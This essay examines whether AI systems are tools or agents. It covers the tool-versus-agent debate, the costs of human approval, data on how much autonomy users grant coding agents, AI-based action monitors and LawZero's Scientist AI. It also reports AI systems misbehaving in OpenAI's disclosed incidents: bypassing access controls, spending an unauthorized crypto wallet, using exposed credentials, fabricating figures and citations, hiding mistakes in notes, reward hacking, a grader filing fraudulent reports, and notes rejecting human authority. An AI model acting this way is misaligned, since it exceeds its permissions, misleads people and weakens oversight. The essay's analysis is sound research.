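The chess engine's scores are the ones Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. The chatbot's scores are theirs for ChatGPT-3.5, and the coding agent's are theirs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. All three systems are old, and a current agent that can finish a week's work would probably score higher on autonomy. The thermostat's scores come from applying Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions. The failures in the last column follow from Margaryan's general statement that machines currently lack these features.

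The thermostat gets the same efficacy score as the coding agent because it warms a real room with no person in between, whereas AlphaGo only changes a Go board. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the efficacy scale as a rough guide whose weightings may need adjusting, and they recognize that a model's scores can change greatly with the tools and access it gets. A more serious problem for this report is that the scale has no clear place for an agent that deletes a company's live database. Such an agent isn't working in a simulation, acting through people or handling physical objects. A growing share of what agents do changes real digital systems directly in this way.

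The coding agent is also hard to classify under the humanist test. It writes a plan before it acts, checks its results against the plan, and can produce text that criticizes its earlier steps. It has some forethought and self-reflection if these are kinds of behaviour. But if they require a subject who means something by the plan, behaviour alone cannot prove that the agent has them, and Margaryan's verdict could still hold after almost any improvement in AI.

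People are also poor judges of intention. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, in which people watched triangles and circles move about and described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. One explanation is that evolution favoured this error because missing a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a bush for one does little harm. Freire and colleagues suggest that fluent language triggers the same tendency, which they call linguistic pareidolia, after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. A neatly written plan is therefore weak evidence of an intention. But the bias doesn't show that an AI system isn't an agent, because people would see an agent whether or not there was one.

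Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents built on language models struggle to satisfy any of the usual criteria of agency, because it is hard to say what the agent is. A language model keeps no record from one call to the next, so the harness must resend the earlier text each time. The same prompt can produce different actions, and a slight rewording can alter what looked like a settled goal. One model may also serve many agents at once. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* similarly denies that a stateless language model is an agent, since it has no memory and pursues no goal across interactions.

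This objection works well against a bare chatbot, but less well against an agent that keeps files and notes and works from them over a long run. Newer agents also behave less erratically than the objection suggests. In METR's tests, GPT-5 often succeeded every time on a given task or failed every time. It may still be unclear whether the agent is the model, the harness or both together, but people can usually say what a particular run did.

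The second premise requires only the functional or the graded sense of agency, because it is about selecting and carrying out actions. A coding agent has considerably more agency than a chatbot in both senses. The humanist sense matters more for deciding whom to blame.

### Borrowed goals

Defenders of the instrument view can accept all of this and object that the system's goals still come from somebody else. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026), by Eric Xing and collaborators, develops this objection in most detail. It analyses agents along five dimensions (goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning) and argues that genuine agency requires a system to have internalized all five. In a typical commercial agent, much of this comes from outside. The user supplies the goal, and the operator assigns the role, such as "senior engineer". The harness determines when to call a tool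 and when to give up, and the developer decides when the model learns something new.

Xing and collaborators call such systems *agentic*, and reserve *agentive* for systems whose abilities arise from within. The learning requirement is especially demanding. Downes (2026) quotes a passage in which the paper "treats learning as continuous and endogenous", so an agent would update its own parameters from both its experience in use and simulated experience. A model whose parameters stay fixed after release doesn't meet this requirement, even if it performs well.

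The paper combines two separate issues: where a system's competence is located, and where its goals come from. The first is largely an engineering matter that developers can change. Xing and collaborators themselves propose a design that would move all five structures inside the system while keeping it under human oversight. The location of the competence also makes little difference to the people the system affects. GPT-6 Astra got its near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with the help of software outside the model, but the combined system still solved them.

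In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane argues that a program has agency only if its goals don't depend on a human. A thermostat regulates the temperature without having the goal of doing so. AI agents can develop complex and unexpected subgoals, but these mean nothing apart from the aims that people have set. Cochrane compares them to a footballer's subgoal of running past a defender, which makes sense only because the player is trying to score. Living things can generate their own goals because their mental activity grows out of keeping themselves alive.

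In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) take a similar position. They consider a system fully autonomous only if it produces and maintains itself, which arguably only living organisms now do, and they call much of "agentic AI" a sophisticated facade.

If an AI system couldn't be an agent because its goals came from outside, humans wouldn't be agents either. Nobody chooses to be hungry, and people get most of their other goals from parents, friends, schools and employers. Chai and Railton note that humans acquire most of their knowledge, skills and goals through social learning.

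That answers the argument from origins, but not a narrower argument that Chai and Railton also give. Today's AI systems mostly get their end goals from the people operating them and are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. Humans and other natural agents also revise their end goals. Someone who goes out to buy a cinema ticket can decide to go for a walk instead because it is a lovely evening, but a user would complain if a ticket-buying AI agent abandoned its task in a similar way.

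A system can act without being able to change its ultimate goals, just as an employee acts when carrying out an employer's plan. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats a system's degree of agency as separate from the authority relationship between the system and its users, so a commanded system can still be an agent. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some operational autonomy, while its objectives and constraints remain grounded in human design and use. The term describes a ticket-buying agent or a coding agent better than either "tool" or "agent" alone.

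Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree rather than an either/or. They describe it as a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A system can have more or less of each, so agency can't be measured on a single scale. Even a sponge larva, which can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, has some claim to be an agent, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room. Chai and Railton also say that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and emotion, so a system can be high on several of these capacities without being much like a person.

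The asymmetry argument does not require AI to have goals of its own, because an AI can do harm while pursuing borrowed ones. Cochrane may be right that a footballer's run past a defender is meaningless without the larger aim of scoring, but the player can still break the defender's leg during the run.

### Behaviour nobody asked for

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later set up a public page of cases in which its models did things their developers neither authorized nor wanted. The first six cases appeared in September, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). The page listed 19 by 16 October, according to her later article, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most of the 19 happened in May or June.

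The count rose from six to 19 in a month because OpenAI published more cases, not because its agents suddenly changed. The disclosures are voluntary and don't include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often agents misbehave. Some cases may also be missing because nobody has noticed them. The four cases added in mid-October all happened in June, but OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September.

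All 19 of OpenAI's cases are malfunctions in the sense that a product did something its maker did not want, but that leaves open whether they are also evidence of agency. A jammed printer is no longer good at printing, whereas in many of these cases the system was still quite good at pursuing its task and went wrong in how it did so.

The cases of fabrication are the easiest to explain without much agency. One model was told to cite a web page but had none to cite, because it had solved the problem by running code, so it uploaded a file and cited that. Another model invented earnings figures for a California county when it could not find the real ones. Language models have always made things up, and both of these did so when their instructions required an answer they didn't have. The second case is somewhat less ordinary, because the model had first searched for the real figures using exposed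 credentials it was not authorized to use.

Other agents turned an internal software repository into a message board, though nobody had told them to use it that way. They posted their progress, asked for help, and acted on what they read. One took other agents' failure to finish as significant evidence that its own answer would be incomplete too. A defender of the view that AI is only a tool could reasonably blame whoever had left the repository open to them, but that access only made the exchange possible.

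Two cases from June are harder to explain as malfunctions. In one, a government website blocked an agent's request for data. The agent got past the access controls and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds, although its reasoning log, the text in which a model works through a problem, contained repeated questions about whether this was ethical. In the other, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment that the task required. In its log, the model first questioned whether it had permission. It then reasoned, much as people sometimes do to justify taking an unlocked bicycle, that anyone could steal the funds because the wallet was public, and that they were "effectively abandoned".

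Both systems met an obstacle, changed their approach and completed a step that nobody had authorized, so they pass the functional test. The payment is also an example of capability without authority. The logs are less useful for the humanist test than they seem. They contain words that a person would use in self-reflection, but both systems went ahead anyway, and a log may not show what led to an action.

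A plausible explanation for such behaviour, and the one that worries Christiano, is that models learn in training to game the score. The grader is often another AI model, and if it overlooks cheating, the model being trained becomes more likely to cheat again. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whom Forlini quotes, thinks this may have caused the Hugging Face incident. The hospital case fits the explanation, since the automated grader did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some responses as correct. Graders can also misbehave. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

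This explanation partly supports the instrument view, because it requires no desire for power and places the fault in a reward that people designed badly. OpenAI responded as a manufacturer might, by tightening security, improving its graders, extending its monitoring and cutting models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. But the explanation also makes it harder to say that people set all of an AI system's goals. If training produced a tendency to get a good score by any means available, that tendency came from people's work even though nobody wanted it.

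In most of these cases, the agents were still working on a task that somebody had assigned. They were trying to get a citation, a dataset or a completed payment, so the cases are good evidence for the second premise but do little to show that AI has ultimate goals of its own. In one case, models left notes for later runs, apparently to hide mistakes, and these notes would have made human oversight less effective.

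One other case fits this pattern less well. During training, an unreleased version of Astra left itself notes 27 times telling it not to be subservient to people in its future work. One note read, "You do not answer to corporations or governments." The notes had no obvious use for any assigned task. Their wording resembles prompts that users have long shared online to get chatbots to ignore their restrictions, so the model may have been reproducing similar text from its training data. Marcus Williams, a researcher at OpenAI, called the behaviour relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern. Even if the notes were only imitation, they could have consequences, because agents do act on notes, as the ones using the message board did.

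## Why AI tools are given more autonomy

An AI that could only give advice would not have downloaded the hospital data or spent the cryptocurrency in OpenAI's incidents. People proposed building advice-only AI more than a decade before such agents existed. The debate about that proposal explains much of why developers built agents anyway.

### An AI that only advises

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought it had assumed that any very intelligent AI would be an agent. His counterexample, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

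Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given their data. A tool then displays the action and the reasons for it, while an agent carries the action out. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so Karnofsky expected they could leave out the execution even in an AI with general intelligence. People could then examine its reasoning without fear that it was misleading them.

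The separation between advising and acting also makes a tool easy to convert into an agent. Several readers pointed out that anyone who has the advising version can replace "display" with "execute". Karnofsky had already heard the argument that developers would do this to outrun their rivals. He answered that such a developer would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of shortsighted greed, and that the remedy was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. But he also described a more respectable route to autonomy, in which programmers whose AI needed to collect more data could drop particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable.

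Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that an advisory AI might itself recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose a company asks such an AI for the best way to cut its cooling costs. A good plan makes full use of the company's resources, including the AI. A technician can adjust the cooling a few times a day, but the AI could do it every minute, so the best plan may be to connect the AI to the controls. Despite the word "want" in the title, this can happen without any desire on the AI's part, as long as its search includes plans in which it does the work.

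One reader objected that an AI told to do a finite task and then stop would not create an agent that carried on. Armstrong replied that telling an AI to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. He is right about a general-purpose adviser that considers every kind of plan, but a narrow tool avoids this problem. The only reason Google Maps never recommends buying a driverless car is that it searches just for routes.

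Armstrong also mentioned an indirect route, in which people consult the AI so often and follow its advice so reliably that it is effectively in charge. Another reader came closest to anticipating what later happened, asking how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

### Are agents also more intelligent?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern claimed in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents are more economically valuable and that learning to act makes a system more intelligent.

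The economic claim relies on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed. Human oversight can also add errors. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, though, and people may remain useful for longer in work where someone has to decide what counts as success.

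Gwern's less obvious claim is that being able to act can make a system more intelligent. Such a system can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. Similarly, organizers who check a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the observations that a fixed-size trial would need. Gwern also argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always just answer instead of acting. This holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, a condition that Gwern states and that several of OpenAI's agents did not meet.

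The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that tools and agents would specialize more than compete. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he thinks training a model to predict fixed data is very hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. He estimates that 99.9% of the computing for a system like GPT-3.5 went into training a large model that only predicts the next word. A small amount of further training then turned that model into a useful chatbot.

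That percentage is probably out of date, because developers have since put far more computing into reinforcement learning. Their newer models can vary how long they reason and choose when to use software tools, much as Gwern expected. Even if Barak is still broadly right, his argument gives little reassurance about agents, because if a non-agent model has nearly all of the intelligence, turning it into an agent takes few extra resources.

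In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested a different design, a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part. Together they could eventually do everything people expect of a superintelligent agent, and agents would be one of many kinds of product they provide. They could also develop new services, so AI research could speed up without any single system rewriting itself.

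Today's coding agents partly fit Drexler's description, because a run starts with a request and stops when the job is done. But one general model does all the jobs, rather than separate services as in his design. Those services would still have to pass work to each other. If a person approves each transfer, the delay that Gwern describes returns, but if software approves them, the whole collection may have as much agency as a single agent.

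### What approval costs

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step takes a machine one minute, and each human approval takes four minutes. The machine's work takes 100 minutes, and approving every step adds a delay of 400 minutes. The second column of figures shows the times if the machine becomes ten times as fast.

| Steps that a person approves | Total time at one minute per step | Total time at six seconds per step |
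|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 500 minutes | 410 minutes |
| One in ten | 140 minutes | 50 minutes |
| None | 100 minutes | 10 minutes |

Suppose one company approves every step its AI takes and a competitor approves one step in ten. The competitor finishes about 3.6 tasks in the time the careful company needs for one, and uses a tenth as much of its reviewers' time per task. If both switch to an AI ten times as fast, the competitor finishes 8.2 tasks for each one the careful company completes, because the careful company still has to review every step and saves only 18% of its time. Better AI therefore puts careful companies at a greater disadvantage, even if the AI is no more trustworthy.

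Requiring approval slows some kinds of work much more than others. If each step were a laboratory experiment that took a day, a four-minute approval would add less than 0.3% to the total time. People can approve every step of such work with little delay, whereas in programming or share trading the approvals take up most of the time.

The faster company also misses errors. Suppose each of a task's 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of a harmful error, for an average of one error per task. A perfect reviewer who checks every step catches every error. If the same reviewer checks only ten steps at random, an average of 0.9 errors per task go unseen, and the chance that at least one gets through is 60%, compared with 63% with no review.

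Checkpoints work better than random checks if the reviewer looks at all the work done since the last checkpoint. The reviewer can then catch an error in step 11 at step 20, though the agent may have built nine more steps on it. This is too late if step 11 sent an email or deleted a database.

A company could instead require approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, approving every irreversible step in the 100-step task would add about three minutes on average. The difficulty is recognizing those steps before the agent takes them.

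Human reviewers also miss dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In each session, the researchers changed one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

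If reviewers did that badly on the 100-step task, approving every step would still let 0.86 errors through on average. A perfect reviewer who checked ten steps at random would miss only slightly more, in less than a third of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the testers weren't working on their own projects. People who really spent four minutes on each request would presumably catch more, but few would study a hundred requests in a row that carefully.

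### How much autonomy people grant

AI companies have openly said they want to sell agents. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools* collects announcements from 2025, including one in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Data from the two companies' coding agents show how far users have adopted such tools.

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every command and every file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that this prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. Users approved 97% of the requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so a high rate was to be expected, but the experiment suggests many people had also stopped reading them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. People evidently exercise judgement when they have one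 substantial decision to make rather than dozens of small ones.

By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Each click saved a little time and probably seemed sensible. Armstrong's reader had asked about this kind of drift.

Anthropic's solution was to automate the approvals. In auto mode, another AI model checks each action and is meant to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on several subscription plans in August. In the experiment with the paid testers, the checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic has a commercial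 interest in this result, since business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

Anthropic's February study measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

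People grant more autonomy as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. They still supervised the agent, but by stepping in when something went wrong rather than approving actions beforehand. This works only if a person notices the problem in time. Among agents that Anthropic's customers had built, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

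*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's own staff use the company's coding agent, Codex, much more heavily than its customers do. On one day in June 2026, the median employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours. An employee at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. Nearly 29% of the staff who used Codex ran five or more agents at once at some point that week, while about two-thirds of users outside the company never ran two at once.

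Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI is not a typical workplace. Its employees know the systems well and can use them without limits, so their use shows what happens when people face few obstacles. By contrast, fewer than 1% of the individual users who were active on ChatGPT or Codex over four weeks had used Codex at all. Karnofsky's picture of an AI that mainly gives advice still fairly describes how most people use AI.

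People who use Codex are giving it larger tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May, 25.6% of a sample of individual users had asked for at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. An AI model estimated those times, so they are rough.

Some companies have become more cautious. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys of organizations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% said they let agents make some changes to live systems based only on automated checks, or planned to within a year. In August the figure was 56%. Company policy rarely changes that much in a month, so part of the drop may come from differences in who answered.

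Caution would still make sense, because skipping approvals saves time only if the agent's work is good enough to use. A company that saves six hours on approvals and then spends two days repairing a live system has lost time. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Gwern allows for such failures by predicting that people will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse than tools.

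Individual users draw similar distinctions. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says he uses auto mode for all his coding, usually with three or four sessions open at once. When Claude Code reviews other people's code for him, he goes back to checking its work himself.

### Keeping AI a tool on purpose

Governments can forbid profitable products and developers can choose to build something else, so competition doesn't make agents inevitable. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to set limits, and Yoshua Bengio is trying to build an alternative to agents.

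Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* treats the letters of AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, as standing for autonomy, generality and intelligence. According to its *Executive summary*, the danger lies in combining high levels of all three, because such a system could replace people entirely. Aguirre would avoid that combination, but developers could still build a highly intelligent system that acts alone in a narrow field, or a highly intelligent general adviser that people direct closely.

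The main loss would be a general-purpose AI that people can leave to do a hard job unsupervised, which the heaviest users of Codex seem to want most. Aguirre argues that tools could still transform medicine, science and education. The approval calculation suggests that he is most likely to be right where experiments or clinical trials already limit the speed of progress, whereas software development would lose much more.

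Aguirre wants governments to set hard caps on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI. He would also make developers of systems that combine all three properties strictly liable for harm, even if they weren't negligent, and give makers of more limited systems some protection from strict liability. Only a few companies make the specialized chips, so governments could enforce the caps through those companies. But a country that adopted the caps alone would give its rivals a competitive advantage, so the United States and China would probably both have to accept them. In late 2026 the caps were still only a proposal, and the agents on sale were moving closer to the combination that Aguirre wants to prevent.

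Bengio's project needs much less agreement to start. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropists, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Fornasiere, Richardson and their LawZero colleagues, including Bengio, say agency depends on affordances (the means a system has to affect the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. They want to limit the first two and increase the third.

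The core of Scientist AI is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. As LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains, the predictor learns to treat a sentence in its training data as a claim somebody made, which may or may not be true. This lets it learn from what people write without imitating them. Training also rewards it only for how well its hypotheses explain the data, not for what happens after people act on its answers. Without this rule, a system that predicted bank failures could improve its record by announcing that a healthy bank was about to fail, because customers would rush to withdraw their money.

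LawZero argues mathematically that, under stated assumptions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous in this way. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to give coordinated dishonest answers to many questions. That would require miscalibrated probabilities, which training penalizes. LawZero proposes to test the assumptions, but the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built around the predictor.

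A predictor can estimate whether a program contains a fault, but it won't spend hours repairing it. Separate code that people can inspect handles any searches or tool use the wider system needs. LawZero maintains that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but users want more than accurate predictions. The design may also give up some intelligence if Gwern is right that systems learn better by acting.

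According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, the first job planned for Scientist AI is to monitor other companies' agents. It would estimate the chance that an action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. Anthropic's checker already does a similar job in Claude Code. If Scientist AI did this more reliably, companies could let their agents run with fewer human approvals, so a successful tool AI might well increase the use of agents. A single company could adopt Scientist AI as a monitor, but replacing agents with it would be much harder, because companies that gave up their agents would need their competitors to do the same.

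By late 2026 Scientist AI had attracted official interest and some resources, but no working product existed. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) names LawZero's research as a potential area of cooperation between the two countries. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and test the system's core components. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and is already researching agentic extensions.

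## How easy access can hide the gap

According to the third premise of the asymmetry argument, ordinary access hides how capable AI systems have become and how much they do unattended. Mike Caulfield, who writes about education and AI, thinks this has already happened. In *What working with agents is like (for educators who don’t know)* (2026), he called the gap between the average person's idea of AI and a practitioner's understanding "so *vast*" that he had tried several times to describe his own work and given up. He thinks many people who talk about AI in education still have a 2024 understanding of it.

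Most people have had little practice with AI. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. In Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), also for Gallup, even frequent users mostly report spending less time searching and writing. Most of them noticed no change in how they collaborate or how much mental effort they put in.

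Rare or modest use doesn't by itself make anyone wrong about AI, but a chatbot could mislead its users about AI in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

### Free, paid and unreleased models

People who don't pay for a chatbot often get a weaker model than people who do, and they may not know it. For example, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, though people might expect the AI they can talk to would be the smartest one. When asked, the voice mode gave April 2024 as the end of its training data. Two years is a long time in this field, given how fast METR's time horizons have grown.

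Willison was responding to a post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, about a growing gap in how people understand AI. Karpathy wrote that voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions", while the most expensive version of Codex could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base or finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Someone who had only seen voice mode would have no reason to expect that Codex could do this.

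In a passage that Willison (2026) posted in February, the analyst Benedict Evans wrote that at least 90% of ChatGPT users don't pay. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports more than 800 million weekly users, so over 700 million of them would be using it for free. Evans also thought OpenAI wanted to use advertising to fund these users' access to its latest and most expensive models, so this part of the gap may shrink.

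A subscription doesn't buy the best model either, because AI companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. GeekRadar (2026), in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, describes six papers of 4 December 2026 in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, which the conjecture ruled out. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers of results that an internal Claude model found on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The Record (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one paper describes a new attack, which doesn't break the encryption standards that the United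 States has adopted.

In October, an internal Claude model had also solved a smaller puzzle that people had failed to solve for years. It worked out in less than half an hour where the unexplained "seed" numbers behind some widely used cryptography standards came from, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

Subscribers could not see any of this in a chat window, but the companies announced all of it, so anyone who follows the news could know that such results were possible. Outsiders have a much harder time learning how far ahead the internal models are. The companies choose which results to publish and have little reason to list the problems their models failed to solve. Outsiders also can't tell from the published results whether a released model could have done the same with as much computing power and expert help. Even METR, after working inside Anthropic,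 could not publish most of its best evidence.

### Conversation and delegation

A chatbot waits after every reply, so the user has to think of the next step. Someone who only asks questions will mostly see a system that answers them.

Caulfield gives an example of a system that can work on the files itself. For a website about US presidents, he has charted more than 30,000 government actions by significance and controversy. The charts were centred on a score of four, which he suspected was not the average, so he asked an AI agent how to adjust them and what the distribution of scores showed about the ratings. The agent inspected the charts' code and found that four was a fixed threshold. It calculated the means for 31,062 events, which were 3.83 for significance and 2.65 for controversy, and suggested three changes.

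One of the agent's suggestions concerned a problem Caulfield hadn't raised. The charts labelled 64% of the events "routine administrative & ceremonial" because both scores fell below four, and the agent pointed out that low scores don't show that an event was routine. Caulfield agreed. A chatbot without access to the files couldn't have found the bad label, though it could have explained what a median is. Still, Caulfield was the one who noticed that something was wrong with the charts and decided which suggestions to accept.

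OpenAI tried to measure how differently people use the same product by counting reasoning tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates while working on an answer. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. Heavy users sent more messages and also got almost three times as much reasoning per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many tokens as the typical Plus user. Among active users of the company's business version, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never tried reasoning.

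The Plus users all paid for the same plan, so price cannot explain the difference between them. OpenAI uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Fidji Simo, who then led OpenAI's products, said in The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* that models could do far more than most people experience day to day.

A company that sells AI naturally prefers this explanation. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* says the warning is also advertising, and that AI may not yet be ready for use everywhere. Evans argues that if people can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT on an average day, talk of a capability gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't clearly meet a need. We can't tell from the token counts whether OpenAI or Evans is right, because a person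 with easy questions needs little reasoning and may know that the model could do more.

### Judging AI by everyday tasks

Someone who asks a chatbot for a polite letter to a landlord can't tell from the reply whether the model could also prove a theorem. Chatbots already wrote such letters well in 2024, and a much stronger model can't write them much better.

Progress has been uneven partly because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Karpathy added that programming is also worth more to business customers, so AI companies put most of their effort there. A programmer who returns to AI after a year therefore finds it much more capable, while someone who asks for recipes may notice little change.

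People's impressions of AI also go out of date when they have no reason to test them again. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes a 2026 talk in which Karpathy said that many people had experienced AI the year before as "a ChatGPT-adjacent thing". He thought they needed to look again because agents had started to work properly in December.

People report uneven benefits from AI, as this account predicts. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Among workers, 55% didn't use AI even once a month, while the 9% who said it saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. In Gallup's figures, 44% of employees in technology use AI daily, compared with 8 to 17% in most other industries. A worker who saves no time with AI may judge it correctly for their own job but still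 underestimate what it can do in general.

But everyday tasks can also make AI look better than it is. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *The efficiency-gain illusion* that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple jobs such as arithmetic and spell-checking. A user who overrates AI as a spell-checker could easily still underrate it as a programmer.

### What a silly mistake suggests

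People reasonably conclude a lot from someone's failure at an easy task. Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong pupils get an easy sum wrong 1% of the time and weak pupils 30%. If the pupil gets it wrong, the chance that the pupil is strong drops from 50% to about 3%. If the mistake is instead on a hard problem that strong pupils get wrong 50% of the time and weak pupils 90%, the chance drops only to about 36%.

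Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason about AI in the same way. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but ChatGPT's success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. A mistake on an easy problem was therefore no worse a sign of its ability than a mistake on a hard one.

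The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's performance expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as when others predicted a human's performance. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after failures on easy problems than on hard ones, and gained more after successes on hard problems.

Silly mistakes reduced actual use as well. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some failures by Dewey, a parenting chatbot most of whose answers are very useful. In a typical pair of failures, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. One answer explains where in the car to install the seat, and the other recommends baby food. Other parents had rated the answers in each pair equally useless. Yet only 39% of those who saw the sillier answers chose to get a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more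 understandable ones.

This is the best evidence that chatbots can lead people to underestimate AI, but the same reasoning can also lead them to overestimate it. Dreyfuss and Raux asked another 117 people to assign problems either to humans or to an AI. Humans were right 78% of the time on problems that are easy for people and 23% of the time on hard ones, while the AI was right 66% of the time on both. With equal numbers of each, the best policy is to give the AI only the hard problems, which yields 72% correct overall, compared with 66% for giving it everything.

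After seeing the result of each choice for 60 rounds, 34% of participants still gave the AI all the work when it had a name and typed out its answers like a person. Only 15% did so when the researchers presented the same AI as a black box. The humanlike interface therefore led more people to trust the AI with work that humans did better.

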